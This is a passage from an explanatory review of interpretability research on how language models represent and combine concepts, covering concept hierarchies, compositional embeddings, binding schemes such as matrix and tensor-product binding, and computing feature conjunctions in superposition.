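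They start from what adding a concept's vector ought to do. Adding "animal" to the stream should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. It follows that all animal words must have the same dot product with the "animal" vector. If "dog" had a larger one than "cat", adding "animal" would also favour dogs. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero. It also follows that the "animal" vector is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "bird", and to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". A mammal vector is thus the animal vector plus a perpendicular refinement, and "tiger" adds another:

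tiger = animal + (mammal − animal) + (tiger − mammal).

The equation holds for any three vectors because the terms cancel. The prediction is that the three terms on the right are perpendicular to one another.

Park and colleagues tested this mainly on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and found similar results for LLaMA-3-8B. They took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They first rescaled the output vectors to vary equally in every direction. For each concept, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the remaining 30%. The held-out words had readings near 1, as predicted, and random words had readings near 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the readings for held-out words also fell to around 0.

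They also added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the stream. This raised the score of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the score of reptile words relative to mammal words by an average of only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs, so many individual pairs shifted, in both directions. Because scores at this step are plain dot products, each pair's shift is the same for every input text. The experiment therefore measures the output vectors again and doesn't show how earlier layers use them.

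Perpendicularity is harder to establish, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a critique of an early version of the work, reported that the pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Park acknowledged that the early version lacked baselines and described those the team had since added. Replacing a concept's parent with a random concept gave cosines far from zero, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the result.

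The other baseline was a bigger problem for the theory. The team shuffled the output vectors but kept the lists nested, so that a "child" concept might consist of dog, sandwich and running, and its "parent" of those three plus France, scientist and diamond. The pattern still appeared, so nested lists were enough to produce it even when the words in them were unrelated. The team then estimated each vector from its own random 70% of the words, so that the lists no longer nested exactly. The real concepts stayed close to perpendicular, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of around −0.2. This is reasonable evidence that part of the pattern comes from meaning, although the estimation method can easily produce the pattern without it.

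We may still learn little from the pattern about how a language model works. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, obtained it from counts of which words appear near each other. They found that word co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance in WordNet. On their fitted curve for a small family tree of organisms, "bird" and "fish", two steps apart, have a normalised co-occurrence of about 0.17, and "bird" and "flower", four steps apart, have about 0.01.

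From this assumption alone, they proved that the main directions of variation among the word vectors follow the tree from coarse to fine. All the words have roughly the same value along the strongest direction. The next direction separates plants from animals, and the two after that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Vectors from word2vec, a simple method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and Gemma 2B's output vectors both matched the prediction much better than shuffled words did. Nava and Wyart applied Park and colleagues' test to vectors computed from the fitted curve and found that these were nearly perpendicular too.

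This result supports only part of the proposal about tigers. The vectors in Nava and Wyart's theory are sums of shared parts. The vector for "bird", for example, consists of a general component, an animal component and a component that sets birds apart from fish. This additive structure needs no special machinery for hierarchies. But it also appears in word2vec, which has no layers that could use the parts, so its presence in a language model doesn't support the claim that the model uses them.

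A hierarchy also supplies only some of the features that make up a concept. It can account for the "cat" in "tiger", but not the stripes, because tigers, tabbies and zebras all have stripes and belong to different branches. Park and colleagues represent a whole category as a shape, such as a triangle with "tiger", "dog" and "elephant" at its corners. The triangle shows that the three differ, but doesn't break the difference down into features such as stripes or size.

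*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) instead describes a concept as a region of the space. Each attribute is a flat boundary with the things that have the attribute on one side, so "tiger" would be the region where the "large", "striped" and "cat" sides overlap. Unlike in a sum, more of "large" can't make up for missing stripes. But this account handles the albino tiger no better, because an animal without stripes falls outside the region.

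### How context moves a concept

So far each concept has had one vector, but the vector at the position of "tiger" changes with the surrounding text. The additive account can include this effect by treating the context as one more term in the sum. A prompt about sensory properties would then add the same vector to "tiger" as to "invoice".

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested something close to this in 23 models with 0.4 billion to 32 billion weights. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into five others that instructed the model to think of the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. They then measured how far and in which direction each of the five prompts moved each word's vector from its position under the neutral prompt.

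The words moved in different directions. The leading direction of variation accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variance, and Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates. Their other measure of spread suggests more agreement, since it implies that a typical displacement lies 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas a random one would be about 90 degrees away. Adding the same vector to every word is therefore a fair first approximation, but it leaves a large remainder that differs from word to word. The remainder is partly systematic. Concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones, and words with many near neighbours in meaning moved less, though both correlations are modest, between about −0.2 and −0.4.

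The remainder is also partly the same in different models. Hu and colleagues predicted how a prompt would move a new word in one model by averaging the movements of other words in that model. They gave the most weight to the words that had moved most like the new word in a second model. These predictions were clearly better than ones made with the averaging weights shuffled. The concepts' positions relative to one another were also similar across models, more similar than the models' similarity to word2vec would explain.

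Similarities between concepts can't show that different models build those concepts from the same components. Rotating the four animal vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged, including the 0.82 between tiger and lion, but afterward none of the original axes stands for "large", "striped" or "cat". The cosines therefore don't determine which directions, if any, the model uses as components.

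### Tests on compounds and phrases

A more direct test of the additive account compares the vector for a whole expression with the vectors for its parts. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) did this in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* with embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector for purposes such as search. They tested three commercial models, from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and the older model BERT, mainly on 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore" and "toothache".

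They tried six ways of predicting the compound's vector from those of its two parts. The simplest was to add the parts. The most successful was ridge regression, which learns one matrix for the first word and another for the second,

predicted whole = A · first + B · second,

with a penalty on large entries in the matrices. This is still a sum, but the matrices can turn and stretch each part before it goes in. A small neural network, which could have learned non-linear rules, did no better.

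| Embedding model | cosine, plain addition | cosine, ridge regression | separation from random pairs, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.501 |

BERT has the highest cosines in the table, but its vectors for unrelated compounds, such as "bookstore" and "seashell", are also very similar to each other. Nagar and colleagues therefore measured how well the predictions stood apart from random pairs (last column), on a scale where 0 means the two distributions coincide and 1 means they don't overlap. By that measure, BERT is the least compositional of the four models. Multiplying the parts entry by entry failed in every case, with cosines near zero or below.

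The researchers also paired 25 adjectives with 25 nouns, including unlikely combinations such as "metal papaya". For the Google and Mistral models, the sum of "red" and "ball" was closer to "red ball" than either word alone was, and nearly as close as "red-colored ball". Arithmetic guarantees part of this advantage. If two vectors of equal length are equally similar to a third, their sum is always more similar to it than either one is. For example, if each has a cosine of 0.7 with the phrase and 0.5 with the other, their sum has a cosine of 0.81 with the phrase. The sum was also closer to "red ball" than full sentences about a red ball were, which is more telling, although in OpenAI's model it had no clear lead over them.

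Invented compounds such as "zoodough" and "widowrise" fitted the sums as well as real ones did. For Mistral, plain addition gave 0.862 on invented compounds and 0.854 on real ones. Nagar and colleagues infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training data. That doesn't follow, since every model in the study had been trained. The obvious comparison would be an untrained network with the same architecture.

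The similarity of the two scores may also mean that the measure isn't sensitive to meaning. Many real compounds don't mean what their parts suggest. A dumbbell isn't a bell and a hamstring isn't made of ham, so a measure that was sensitive to meaning ought to score real compounds noticeably lower than "zoodough". The high cosines may partly reflect spelling, since a compound contains the letters of its parts and probably some of the same tokens, while "tiger" has no such overlap with words for its features. These results are good evidence that a sum approximates what models do with "red ball", but they don't show whether the vector for "tiger" contains anything like "striped".

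In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) had already asked whether the directions that extraction methods find can be added in this way. They began with labelled data, such as pictures of red, green and blue spheres, cubes and cylinders. They averaged the vectors of all red objects to get a vector for "red", and did the same for the shapes and for combinations such as "red sphere". They then tested how well a linear model could predict a combination's vector from the vectors of its parts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 1.000 for the coloured shapes, 0.808 for birds of various colours and sizes, and 0.625 for true and false statements on three topics. Random directions scored 0.568, 0.445 and 0.461 respectively.

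Directions that standard methods found without labels generally did worse, even when they identified their own concept well. One method found directions for "white birds" and "small birds", but their sum didn't pick out small white birds. Olah's warning about probes applies here too, since a direction can be accurate by itself and still be useless for building other concepts.

Stein and colleagues found that colour vectors were roughly perpendicular to shape vectors but not to one another. The second finding is partly a result of how they measured it. They subtracted the overall average first, which forces the vectors of three equally common colours to sum to zero, and perpendicular vectors can't do that. The pattern still makes sense for a model that is short of space, because red and blue never have to describe the same object, so their vectors can overlap. Stein and colleagues' method,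 Compositional Concept Extraction, looks for a whole group of directions at once, such as the colours, then removes the part of the space they occupy before looking for the next group. It recovered the coloured shapes perfectly. On the birds and the statements it scored 0.648 and 0.545, about the same as the best older methods, so it seems to work best when concepts separate as cleanly as the method assumes.

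### Predicting errors from angles

If models combine features by adding them, they should make more mistakes when the features overlap. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to predict which combinations a model would get wrong before giving it any of them.

Lu and colleagues start from a disagreement with Olah over whether superposition and composition have to conflict. According to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements, an ideal decoder can recover a handful of active features exactly when there is no noise, even if their directions overlap. With noise, recovery gets less reliable as the directions get closer together. Lu and colleagues assume that real models are noisy decoders, so overlap should make features harder to recover in practice.

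They give each combination an interference score. For each feature, they add up the absolute cosines between it and the other features in the combination. They then divide the largest total by the number of features. Suppose the cosine is 0.1 between "large" and "striped", 0.2 between "large" and "cat", and 0.6 between "striped" and "cat". The totals are 0.3 for "large", 0.7 for "striped" and 0.8 for "cat", so the score is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. If all three features were perpendicular to each other, the score would be 0.

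They first tested the score on small transformers they trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". They varied the models' width and trained them on between 4 and 80% of the possible commands. Leaving aside models that got almost everything wrong or almost everything right, commands with higher scores were harder in every case. The length of the command and how often its words occurred together in training didn't explain the effect.

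They then tested full-sized language models on two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. They kept only questions where the model could answer both steps separately, so that any error had to come from combining them. They took the vectors from the separate questions, here "author of 1984" and "birthyear of George Orwell". When they grouped the questions by score, the correlation between a group's score and Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was −0.855. Grouping averages out much of the variation between questions, so the score predicts errors on single questions less well than this figure suggests. It still identified individual errors better than the baseline did, and the results for OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were similar.

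A third experiment treated a question in a foreign language as a combination of a fact and a language. The researchers took the fact's vector from the English question and represented the language by a set of directions from ordinary text in that language. For Llama-3.2-3B, more overlap between the fact's vector and the language's directions correlated with more errors in every language they tested.

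This evidence is correlational. Nobody moved two features apart to see whether the model then combined them better, and two questions whose vectors lie close together may be hard to combine for some other reason. The vectors are also rough stand-ins for features, because they are activations from whole questions. Their angles became a good guide only after the researchers subtracted the average for each type of prompt.

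The score also depends on which vectors one counts as ingredients, even if the model stays the same. On Park and colleagues' account, the "mammal" vector is the "animal" vector plus a refinement perpendicular to it. If the refinement is as long as the "animal" vector, "animal" and "mammal" have a cosine of 0.71, and the score for the pair is 0.35. If the ingredients are instead "animal" and the refinement, the score is 0 because they are perpendicular.

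The one exception in the language experiment was Chinese questions in Qwen2.5-14B, where the score did no better than the baseline. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model saw so much Chinese in training that it may represent some facts directly in Chinese, without combining a language-neutral fact with a language. If so, "tiger" could be a similar case. The angles between "large", "striped" and "cat" might predict how well a model handles the phrase "large striped cat", but not how well it handles "tiger", if it has learned to represent that concept directly.

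## Keeping properties attached to the right thing

"A striped cat on a large rug" and "a large cat on a striped rug" describe different scenes in the same words. If a model represented each scene by adding up the vectors for its features, both would come out as

striped + cat + large + rug + on,

and no later layer could tell them apart. Binding means recording which property belongs to which thing, and cognitive scientists call the question of how a neural network could do this the binding problem. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently poor at such relations. Wattenberg and Viégas survey the replies in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*.

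A transformer avoids part of the problem by keeping a separate vector for each token. It can add "striped" to the vector at "cat" and "large" to the vector at "rug" without confusing which property belongs to which thing. But a single vector, such as the one at the full stop after the sentence, can also hold information about several things.

The model could also have a separate feature for every pairing of a property with a thing, as in Thorpe's local code, but 1,000 properties and 10,000 things would take ten million features.

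### Matrix binding

Additive matrix binding is still a sum, but it transforms each item before adding it. To store x and y in one vector, the model uses two fixed matrices, A and B:

r = Ax + By.

Swapping the items gives Ay + Bx, which is generally a different vector.

Four dimensions are enough for an example. Let "large" be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "striped" be (0, 1, 0, 0), and leave out the cat and the rug themselves. A marks the cat's properties and leaves vectors as they are. B marks the rug's properties and moves every entry two places to the right, so that B·large is (0, 0, 1, 0) and B·striped is (0, 0, 0, 1). The striped cat on the large rug is then

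r = A·striped + B·large = (0, 1, 1, 0).

A later layer reads whether the cat is striped by taking the dot product of r with A·striped. The result is 1, so the cat is striped. The dot product with B·large is also 1, so the rug is large, and the other two dot products are 0. The vector for a large cat on a striped rug is (1, 0, 0, 1), which flips all four readings.

This works perfectly because the four directions have four dimensions to themselves. Suppose the model has only two, with "large" as (1, 0), "striped" as (0, 1), and B as a rotation by 45 degrees. The two scenes still have different vectors, (0.71, 1.71) and (0.29, 0.71), but the readings now interfere with one another:

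| Reading | Striped cat, large rug (4 dimensions) | Large cat, striped rug (4 dimensions) | Striped cat, large rug (2 dimensions) | Large cat, striped rug (2 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat is large | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| cat is striped | 1 | 0 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| rug is large | 1 | 0 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| rug is striped | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

In the last column, the readings wrongly favour a striped cat on a large rug. Each bound item needs its own full set of directions, so binding two items doubles the number the model has to fit in. Large models have much more room. In 4,096 dimensions, with 20 other features active in random directions, the typical error in a reading is only about 0.07. Attention heads already add transformed vectors from other positions to the stream, so their OV matrices could serve as A and B.

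Matrix binding also preserves recipes. If "tiger" is the sum of "large", "striped" and "cat", then

A·tiger = A·large + A·striped + A·cat,

so a model can bind a tiger to its place in a scene and still read off the stripes.

### Fillers, roles and tags

Tensor products distinguish a stored item, called the filler, from its place in the structure, called the role. In the fraction 3/7, the fillers are 3 and 7, and their roles are numerator and denominator. For each filler and its role, the model multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers. It then adds the grids together.

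Suppose "large" is (1, 0), "striped" is (0, 1), the cat's role is (1, 1) and the rug's role is (1, −1). Putting "striped" in the cat's role gives a grid with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and putting "large" in the rug's role gives one with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). Their sum has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). The dot products of these rows with (½, ½) are 0 and 1, which gives the cat's property as (0, 1), or "striped". Using (½, −½) instead gives the rug's property as (1, 0), or "large". If the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1), each property would have its own column. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) therefore treats separate slots as a special case of tensor products.

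The grids grow quickly. A filler of 1,000 numbers and a role of 100 make 100,000, and each level of nesting multiplies the size again, which is why *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* dismisses plain tensor products as impractical. The usual remedy is to compress the grid into a shorter vector:

r = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where ⊗ is the multiplication just described, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. For any one role, W(f ⊗ r) is some matrix times f. Compressed tensor products are therefore a kind of matrix binding in which the role determines the matrix.

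Reference schemes work across tokens instead. The vectors at "striped" and "cat" would share one arbitrary tag, and those at "large" and "rug" would share another. A later layer could match the tags to link each property to its object, much as a database links two records by an ID number. Wattenberg and Viégas cite work by Feng and Steinhardt that found signs of such tags in language models. Because the tags may be effectively random from one text to the next, a method for finding meaningful directions could miss them.

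### Echo features

Matrix binding makes it harder to list a model's concepts, because the same concept can appear as two different directions. In the four-dimensional example, "striped" is (0, 1, 0, 0) when it describes the cat and (0, 0, 0, 1) when it describes the rug. These directions are perpendicular, so the angle between them doesn't show that they represent the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call such directions, v and Av, echo features. They argue that a sparse autoencoder given vectors of the form x + Ay would probably list both directions, and so count each concept twice.

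Echoes could also make the best direction for detecting a concept differ from the best one for changing the model's behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one. "Toxic" then has one direction, v, for the current word and another, Av, for the word before. Suppose researchers train a probe only on the last word of each prompt, which is always a harmless word like "the". The probe will learn Av. It may be accurate, but if the model's next word depends more on v, subtracting Av will do little to make the output less toxic. The best correction would subtract some of each, in proportions researchers would have to find by experiment.

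Their argument is conjectural but testable. If a single matrix matched up many pairs of apparently redundant features, that would be strong evidence for echoes.

### Fitting fillers and roles to language models

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether trained networks follow the compressed tensor formula. Its procedure, DISCOVER, starts with a researcher's guess about the fillers and roles in an input. It then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's vectors match the network's as closely as possible. Finally, the researchers substitute the formula's vectors for the network's and count how often the output is still correct.

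The first experiments used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the substitutes gave the right output at least 97% of the time on average, for every task and network design. Giving all the letters the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, worked badly. Defining a letter's role by its two neighbours also worked badly, even though it allowed 729 roles instead of 21, so the good results don't come merely from having more numbers to adjust.

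The team next examined seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the model's vector at the full stop. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no mistakes with either the real vectors or the formula's vectors. For more complex sentences, it did better with the formula's vectors. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the decoder reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the formula's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model follows the formula only approximately. The formula's vectors also have an advantage, since DISCOVER computes them from the correct words and they contain nothing else.

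A new decoder can't show what the model itself uses, so the researchers also replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for the variable parts of the input with substitutes at every layer. They tested it on six kinds of task in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. When the substitutes used roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

They could also edit one part of a structure by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. In "−2 + 3 × −4", replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved a property from one thing to another. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", an edit could make the model respond as if the economists were the polite ones. Moving an adjective like this succeeded 98% of the time in one grammar task, and the average over 31 types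 of edit was 90.3%. This is good evidence for the use claim in these tasks.

Changing a word usually worked even when the researchers edited only the vectors at that word's own position. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless they edited the other positions too, so the structure seems to be spread over several tokens.

The model might still have a separate entry for every pairing, such as "polite economists". To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some filler-role pairs while fitting the formula. If the entries were arbitrary, the fitted formula would have no basis for predicting the withheld ones. It predicted them clearly better than guesswork in nearly every case, though not for GPT-OSS's arithmetic.

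The researchers supplied the roles to DISCOVER, including which noun was the subject, so it doesn't explain how a network determines them. They also chose tasks that a simple program could solve. They point out that many binding schemes are special cases of their formula, so a good fit can't show which one a network uses.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, applied the formula to sentences like "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. It accounted for over 90% of the variance in the vectors of three embedding models, and over 60% in those of three language models at the full stop. The formula may therefore not account for a substantial part of the language models' vectors.

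Zhang and McCoy constructed probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patches from the fitted vectors, without training or running them in the usual way. The probes largely matched trained ones, and the patches reproduced the results of ordinary patching almost exactly, with correlations above 0.999. Their probes for "actor" as subject and "actor" as object use the same filler vector with different roles. These are echo features in Wattenberg and Viégas's sense, and the formula gives the matrices that connect them.

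The results are less impressive than they look because the fixed sentence pattern allows only 159 combinations of word and role. A table with one arbitrary vector for each combination would pass most of these tests. In an exploratory experiment, the formula did generalise to withheld combinations, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Earlier tests on GPT-2 and CLIP

Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, had looked for binding in the weights themselves. Vector symbolic architectures build structures by adding and binding vectors. The researchers tried to explain the input weights of neurons in GPT-2 small as unweighted sums of word vectors and vectors that earlier components write. In the first layer, the input weights of more than 80% of neurons had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with such a sum. In the middle layers,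 30 to 50% reached 0.3.

These cosines are weak evidence, because the method picks the best matches from a very long list. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 word vectors in 768 dimensions. If they were all random, the sum of the 40 closest to a random target would have a cosine of about 0.6 with that target. Some of the sums make sense, which is stronger evidence. One neuron's list is mostly first names, such as Chris, Kevin and Jeff.

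The evidence for binding, as opposed to adding, is weaker. Knittel and colleagues found that the vectors in the attention matrices are nearly perpendicular, as matrix binding requires, but the same would be true of random matrices of that size. They describe their findings as preliminary.

CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, is a harder case because it turns each picture or caption into a single vector. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) tested it on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, with five labels to choose from. With one object, CLIP chose correctly 92% of the time on the main test set. With two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong labels included "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and its score fell to 31%. A model that detected only which colours and shapes were present would have to guess among three labels and score about 33%.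 Replacing CLIP's text encoder with one built from fillers and roles didn't help.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) narrowed the failure to the matching of pictures to captions. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh explain how this can happen in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026). They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly a sum of vectors for whole objects. When they subtracted the parts due to individual colours and shapes, a probe could still identify the objects 99% of the time from captions and 85% from pictures. Each object's vector must therefore contain information specific to its combination of colour and shape.

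That extra component doesn't seem to follow a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from lists of colours and shapes. For pictures of unfamiliar combinations, the predicted vectors identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have learned something close to a separate entry for each combination, and its picture and caption encoders learned different entries.

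This isn't an inherent limit of such models. Uselis and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on artificial scenes, and the models learned to bind combinations they had never seen. They needed to see about half of the possible objects in training when there were 400, and about 40% when there were 125,000. A formula that multiplied feature vectors together predicted the resulting representations well, while a plain sum captured the features but not which belonged together.

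### Which concepts need binding

The concept "tiger" may not need binding, because "large", "striped" and "cat" all describe the same animal, so there is no arrangement to record and a sum is enough. McCoy and colleagues found that a plain sum also closely approximated networks that sorted letters into alphabetical order, a task where the original order doesn't matter. A model does need binding when a text mentions a tiger and a zebra and it has to keep their properties apart in one vector, but this need comes from the scene rather than from the concept of a tiger.

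Other concepts have parts that describe different things. A centaur has a human torso and a horse's legs, and a creature with a horse's torso and human legs would be different, even though "human," "horse," "torso" and "legs" describe both. "Lender" and "borrower" both involve two people and a loan, and differ only in who gives and who receives. A sum of features can't represent these differences unless some features already include the role, as "has a horse's legs" does.

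Even "tiger" belongs to this group if its recipe includes colours. The dictionary's tiger is tawny yellow with blackish stripes, and a black animal with tawny stripes would have the same colours. But nearly every tiger has the same arrangement, so a model wouldn't have to compute it each time. It could learn a single feature for "black stripes" and add that to the sum, provided something in the network can detect when "black" applies to "stripes".

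## Detecting a combination in the feed-forward layers

A sum can contain "large", "striped" and "cat" together, but adding them doesn't test whether all three are present. In the four-animal table, adding the three readings gives 3 for the tiger and 2 for each of the other animals. If a model wrote facts about tigers, such as their link with Bengal, in proportion to this score, it would link a zebra to Bengal two thirds as strongly as it links a tiger.

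Subtracting 2 from the score gives the tiger 1 and the other three animals 0, but it gives −2 to a goldfish, which has none of the three properties. The goldfish would then count against Bengal twice as strongly as a tiger counts for it. Changing the weights or the constant doesn't help. An animal with none of the properties gets 0 only if the constant is 0. An animal with just one property then gets 0 only if that property's weight is 0. All three weights must therefore be 0, so the tiger gets 0 too.

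A neuron in a feed-forward layer can do better because it isn't linear. With ReLU for the function that turns negative numbers into zero, the neuron from the discussion of primitive concepts computes

a = ReLU(large + striped + cat − 2)

and so gives 1 for the tiger and 0 for the other seven combinations of the three properties. It detects a conjunction, or logical AND. Suppose its write direction has a dot product of 2 with the output vector for "Bengal". If no later layer interferes, the neuron raises the logit of "Bengal" by 2 after a tiger, which multiplies that word's odds against an unaffected word by about 7.4. After a lion or a goldfish it adds nothing.

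The model needs a neuron that detects the combination for facts about tigers that don't follow from adding up what is true of the parts, such as their association with Bengal, Shere Khan and Blake's poem. Many other facts don't require one. A later layer can get "eats meat" from "cat" alone, and it can predict fairly well whether an animal is dangerous from a weighted sum of "large" and "cat".

If interference from overlapping features raises the lion's total from 2 to 2.3, the neuron outputs 0.3 and writes some Bengal after a lion. A neuron that computes ReLU(2 × total − 5) instead outputs 0 for the lion as long as its total is no higher than 2.5. It still outputs 1 for a perfect tiger, but it doubles errors in the tiger's total, so a tiger with a total of 2.7 gets only 0.4.

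Other logical operations are harder. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) includes proofs that one ReLU neuron can compute the AND of any number of yes-or-no inputs, but not their OR or their XOR. For two inputs, OR means that at least one is on and XOR that exactly one is. The problem with XOR is easy to see. If each input alone is enough to bring the output from zero to 1, both together bring it to at least 2, when it ought to return to 0. Two neurons are enough, since

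x XOR y = ReLU(x + y) − 2 · ReLU(x + y − 1).

Many recent models have gated neurons, which multiply two readings and so can easily detect a conjunction of two features. If one reading is "black" and the other is "stripes", their product is 1 only when both are 1. For the tiger, one reading could be "striped" and the other could be "large" + "cat" − 1, passed through a gate that cuts off negative values. Real gates are smoother, so the outputs wouldn't be exactly 0 and 1.

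### Computing every pair at once

A model that gave each conjunction of features its own neuron would soon run out of neurons. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, while a feed-forward layer with four times as many neurons as a 4,096-dimensional stream has 16,384. Most of the pairs are useless, but *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that one layer can compute every pair with far fewer neurons than pairs, as long as only a few features are active at a time.

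The construction starts with features that are each 0 or 1 and have their own input. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two features in its subset are active. A later layer detects whether "large" and "striped" are both active by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read both.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with probability 1/10. About 100 neurons then read both "large" and "striped", and about 10 of those also read "cat". If "large" and "cat" are on but "striped" is off, those 10 neurons output 1 and the other 90 output 0, so the average over the 100 neurons is 0.1 when it should be 0.

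| Active features | Correct value of "large AND striped" | Expected reading |
|---|---|---|
| large, striped | 1 | 1 |
| large, striped, cat | 1 | 1.1 |
| large | 0 | 0 |
| large, cat | 0 | 0.1 |
| two unrelated features | 0 | 0.01 |

The errors are small because a third feature seldom falls in the same subset as both members of the pair. They grow with the number of active features, by about 0.1 for each extra feature when "large" is on. Each neuron takes input from about 100 features and contributes to the readings for nearly 5,000 pairs, most of them unrelated, so no single neuron represents "large AND striped".

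The general proof considers d neurons and m features, of which at most s are active at once. Each neuron reads each feature with probability (log m)²/√d, so about (log m)⁴ neurons read any given pair. The error is at most of the order of s²(log m)²/√d if at least one member of the pair is active, and s³(log m)⁴/d if neither is. Both bounds shrink as the layer gets wider, and Hänni and colleagues conclude that for fixed s, a width of the order of (log m)⁸/ε² keeps every error below ε.

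This formula describes how the number of neurons grows with the number of features, m, but is useless for estimating how many neurons are needed. When m rises from a thousand to a million, the number of pairs rises a millionfold, while the number of neurons rises only 256-fold. But for a thousand features and an error of 0.1, the formula with natural logarithms and no constant gives about 520 million neurons, a thousand times the number of pairs. The example with 10,000 neurons uses far fewer because it allows larger errors for a few triples of features. There are so many triples that a few will share 30 neurons instead of 10, and their error will be 0.3.

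The same method works for triples such as "large", "striped" and "cat", with a bias of −2. Fewer neurons read all three features of a triple than both features of a pair, so each neuron has to read more features. For 100 of the 10,000 neurons to read each triple, the probability that a neuron reads a given feature has to rise from 0.1 to about 0.22, and the error from each extra active feature rises with it.

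### Overlapping inputs and the cost of a recipe

Neurons in a transformer read from the residual stream, where features overlap, instead of having a separate input for each feature. A neuron therefore picks up a little interference from every feature it reads, including the many that are inactive.

Hänni and colleagues give more than one figure for the width this requires. Ignoring logarithms, the abstract gives m^(2/3) and Theorem 2 gives √m/ε². For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m is 1,000. A rough estimate supports the abstract's figure, at least for the random subsets. With connection probability 1/√d, each neuron reads m/√d features, each with an error of about 1/√d. The total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so it is about √m/d^(3/4), which is small only if d is larger than m^(2/3).

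Theorem 2 may still be correct, because a corollary in the same paper allows m to be any fixed power of d when the layer has dense random weights. Inactive features add nothing to the stream, so the neurons in such a layer receive a random mixture of only the few active features, rather than reading features one by one. However, the proof sketch for Theorem 2 uses the random subsets instead.

Errors would also build up if a model computed conjunctions of conjunctions over many layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate their AND layers with error-correcting layers, which reduce interference before the next step. A network of width about m^(2/3)s² can then carry out a long sequence of logical steps on m features. They mention weak evidence of similar error correction in GPT-2 small, whose output hardly changes when researchers move its activations a short distance.

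In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a lower bound on the width. They consider a network whose weights can be set to compute any list of m′ pairwise ANDs. The weights must specify the list, which takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer with n neurons and n inputs has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least of the order of √(m′ log m′). This means that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, although n dimensions can represent exponentially many.

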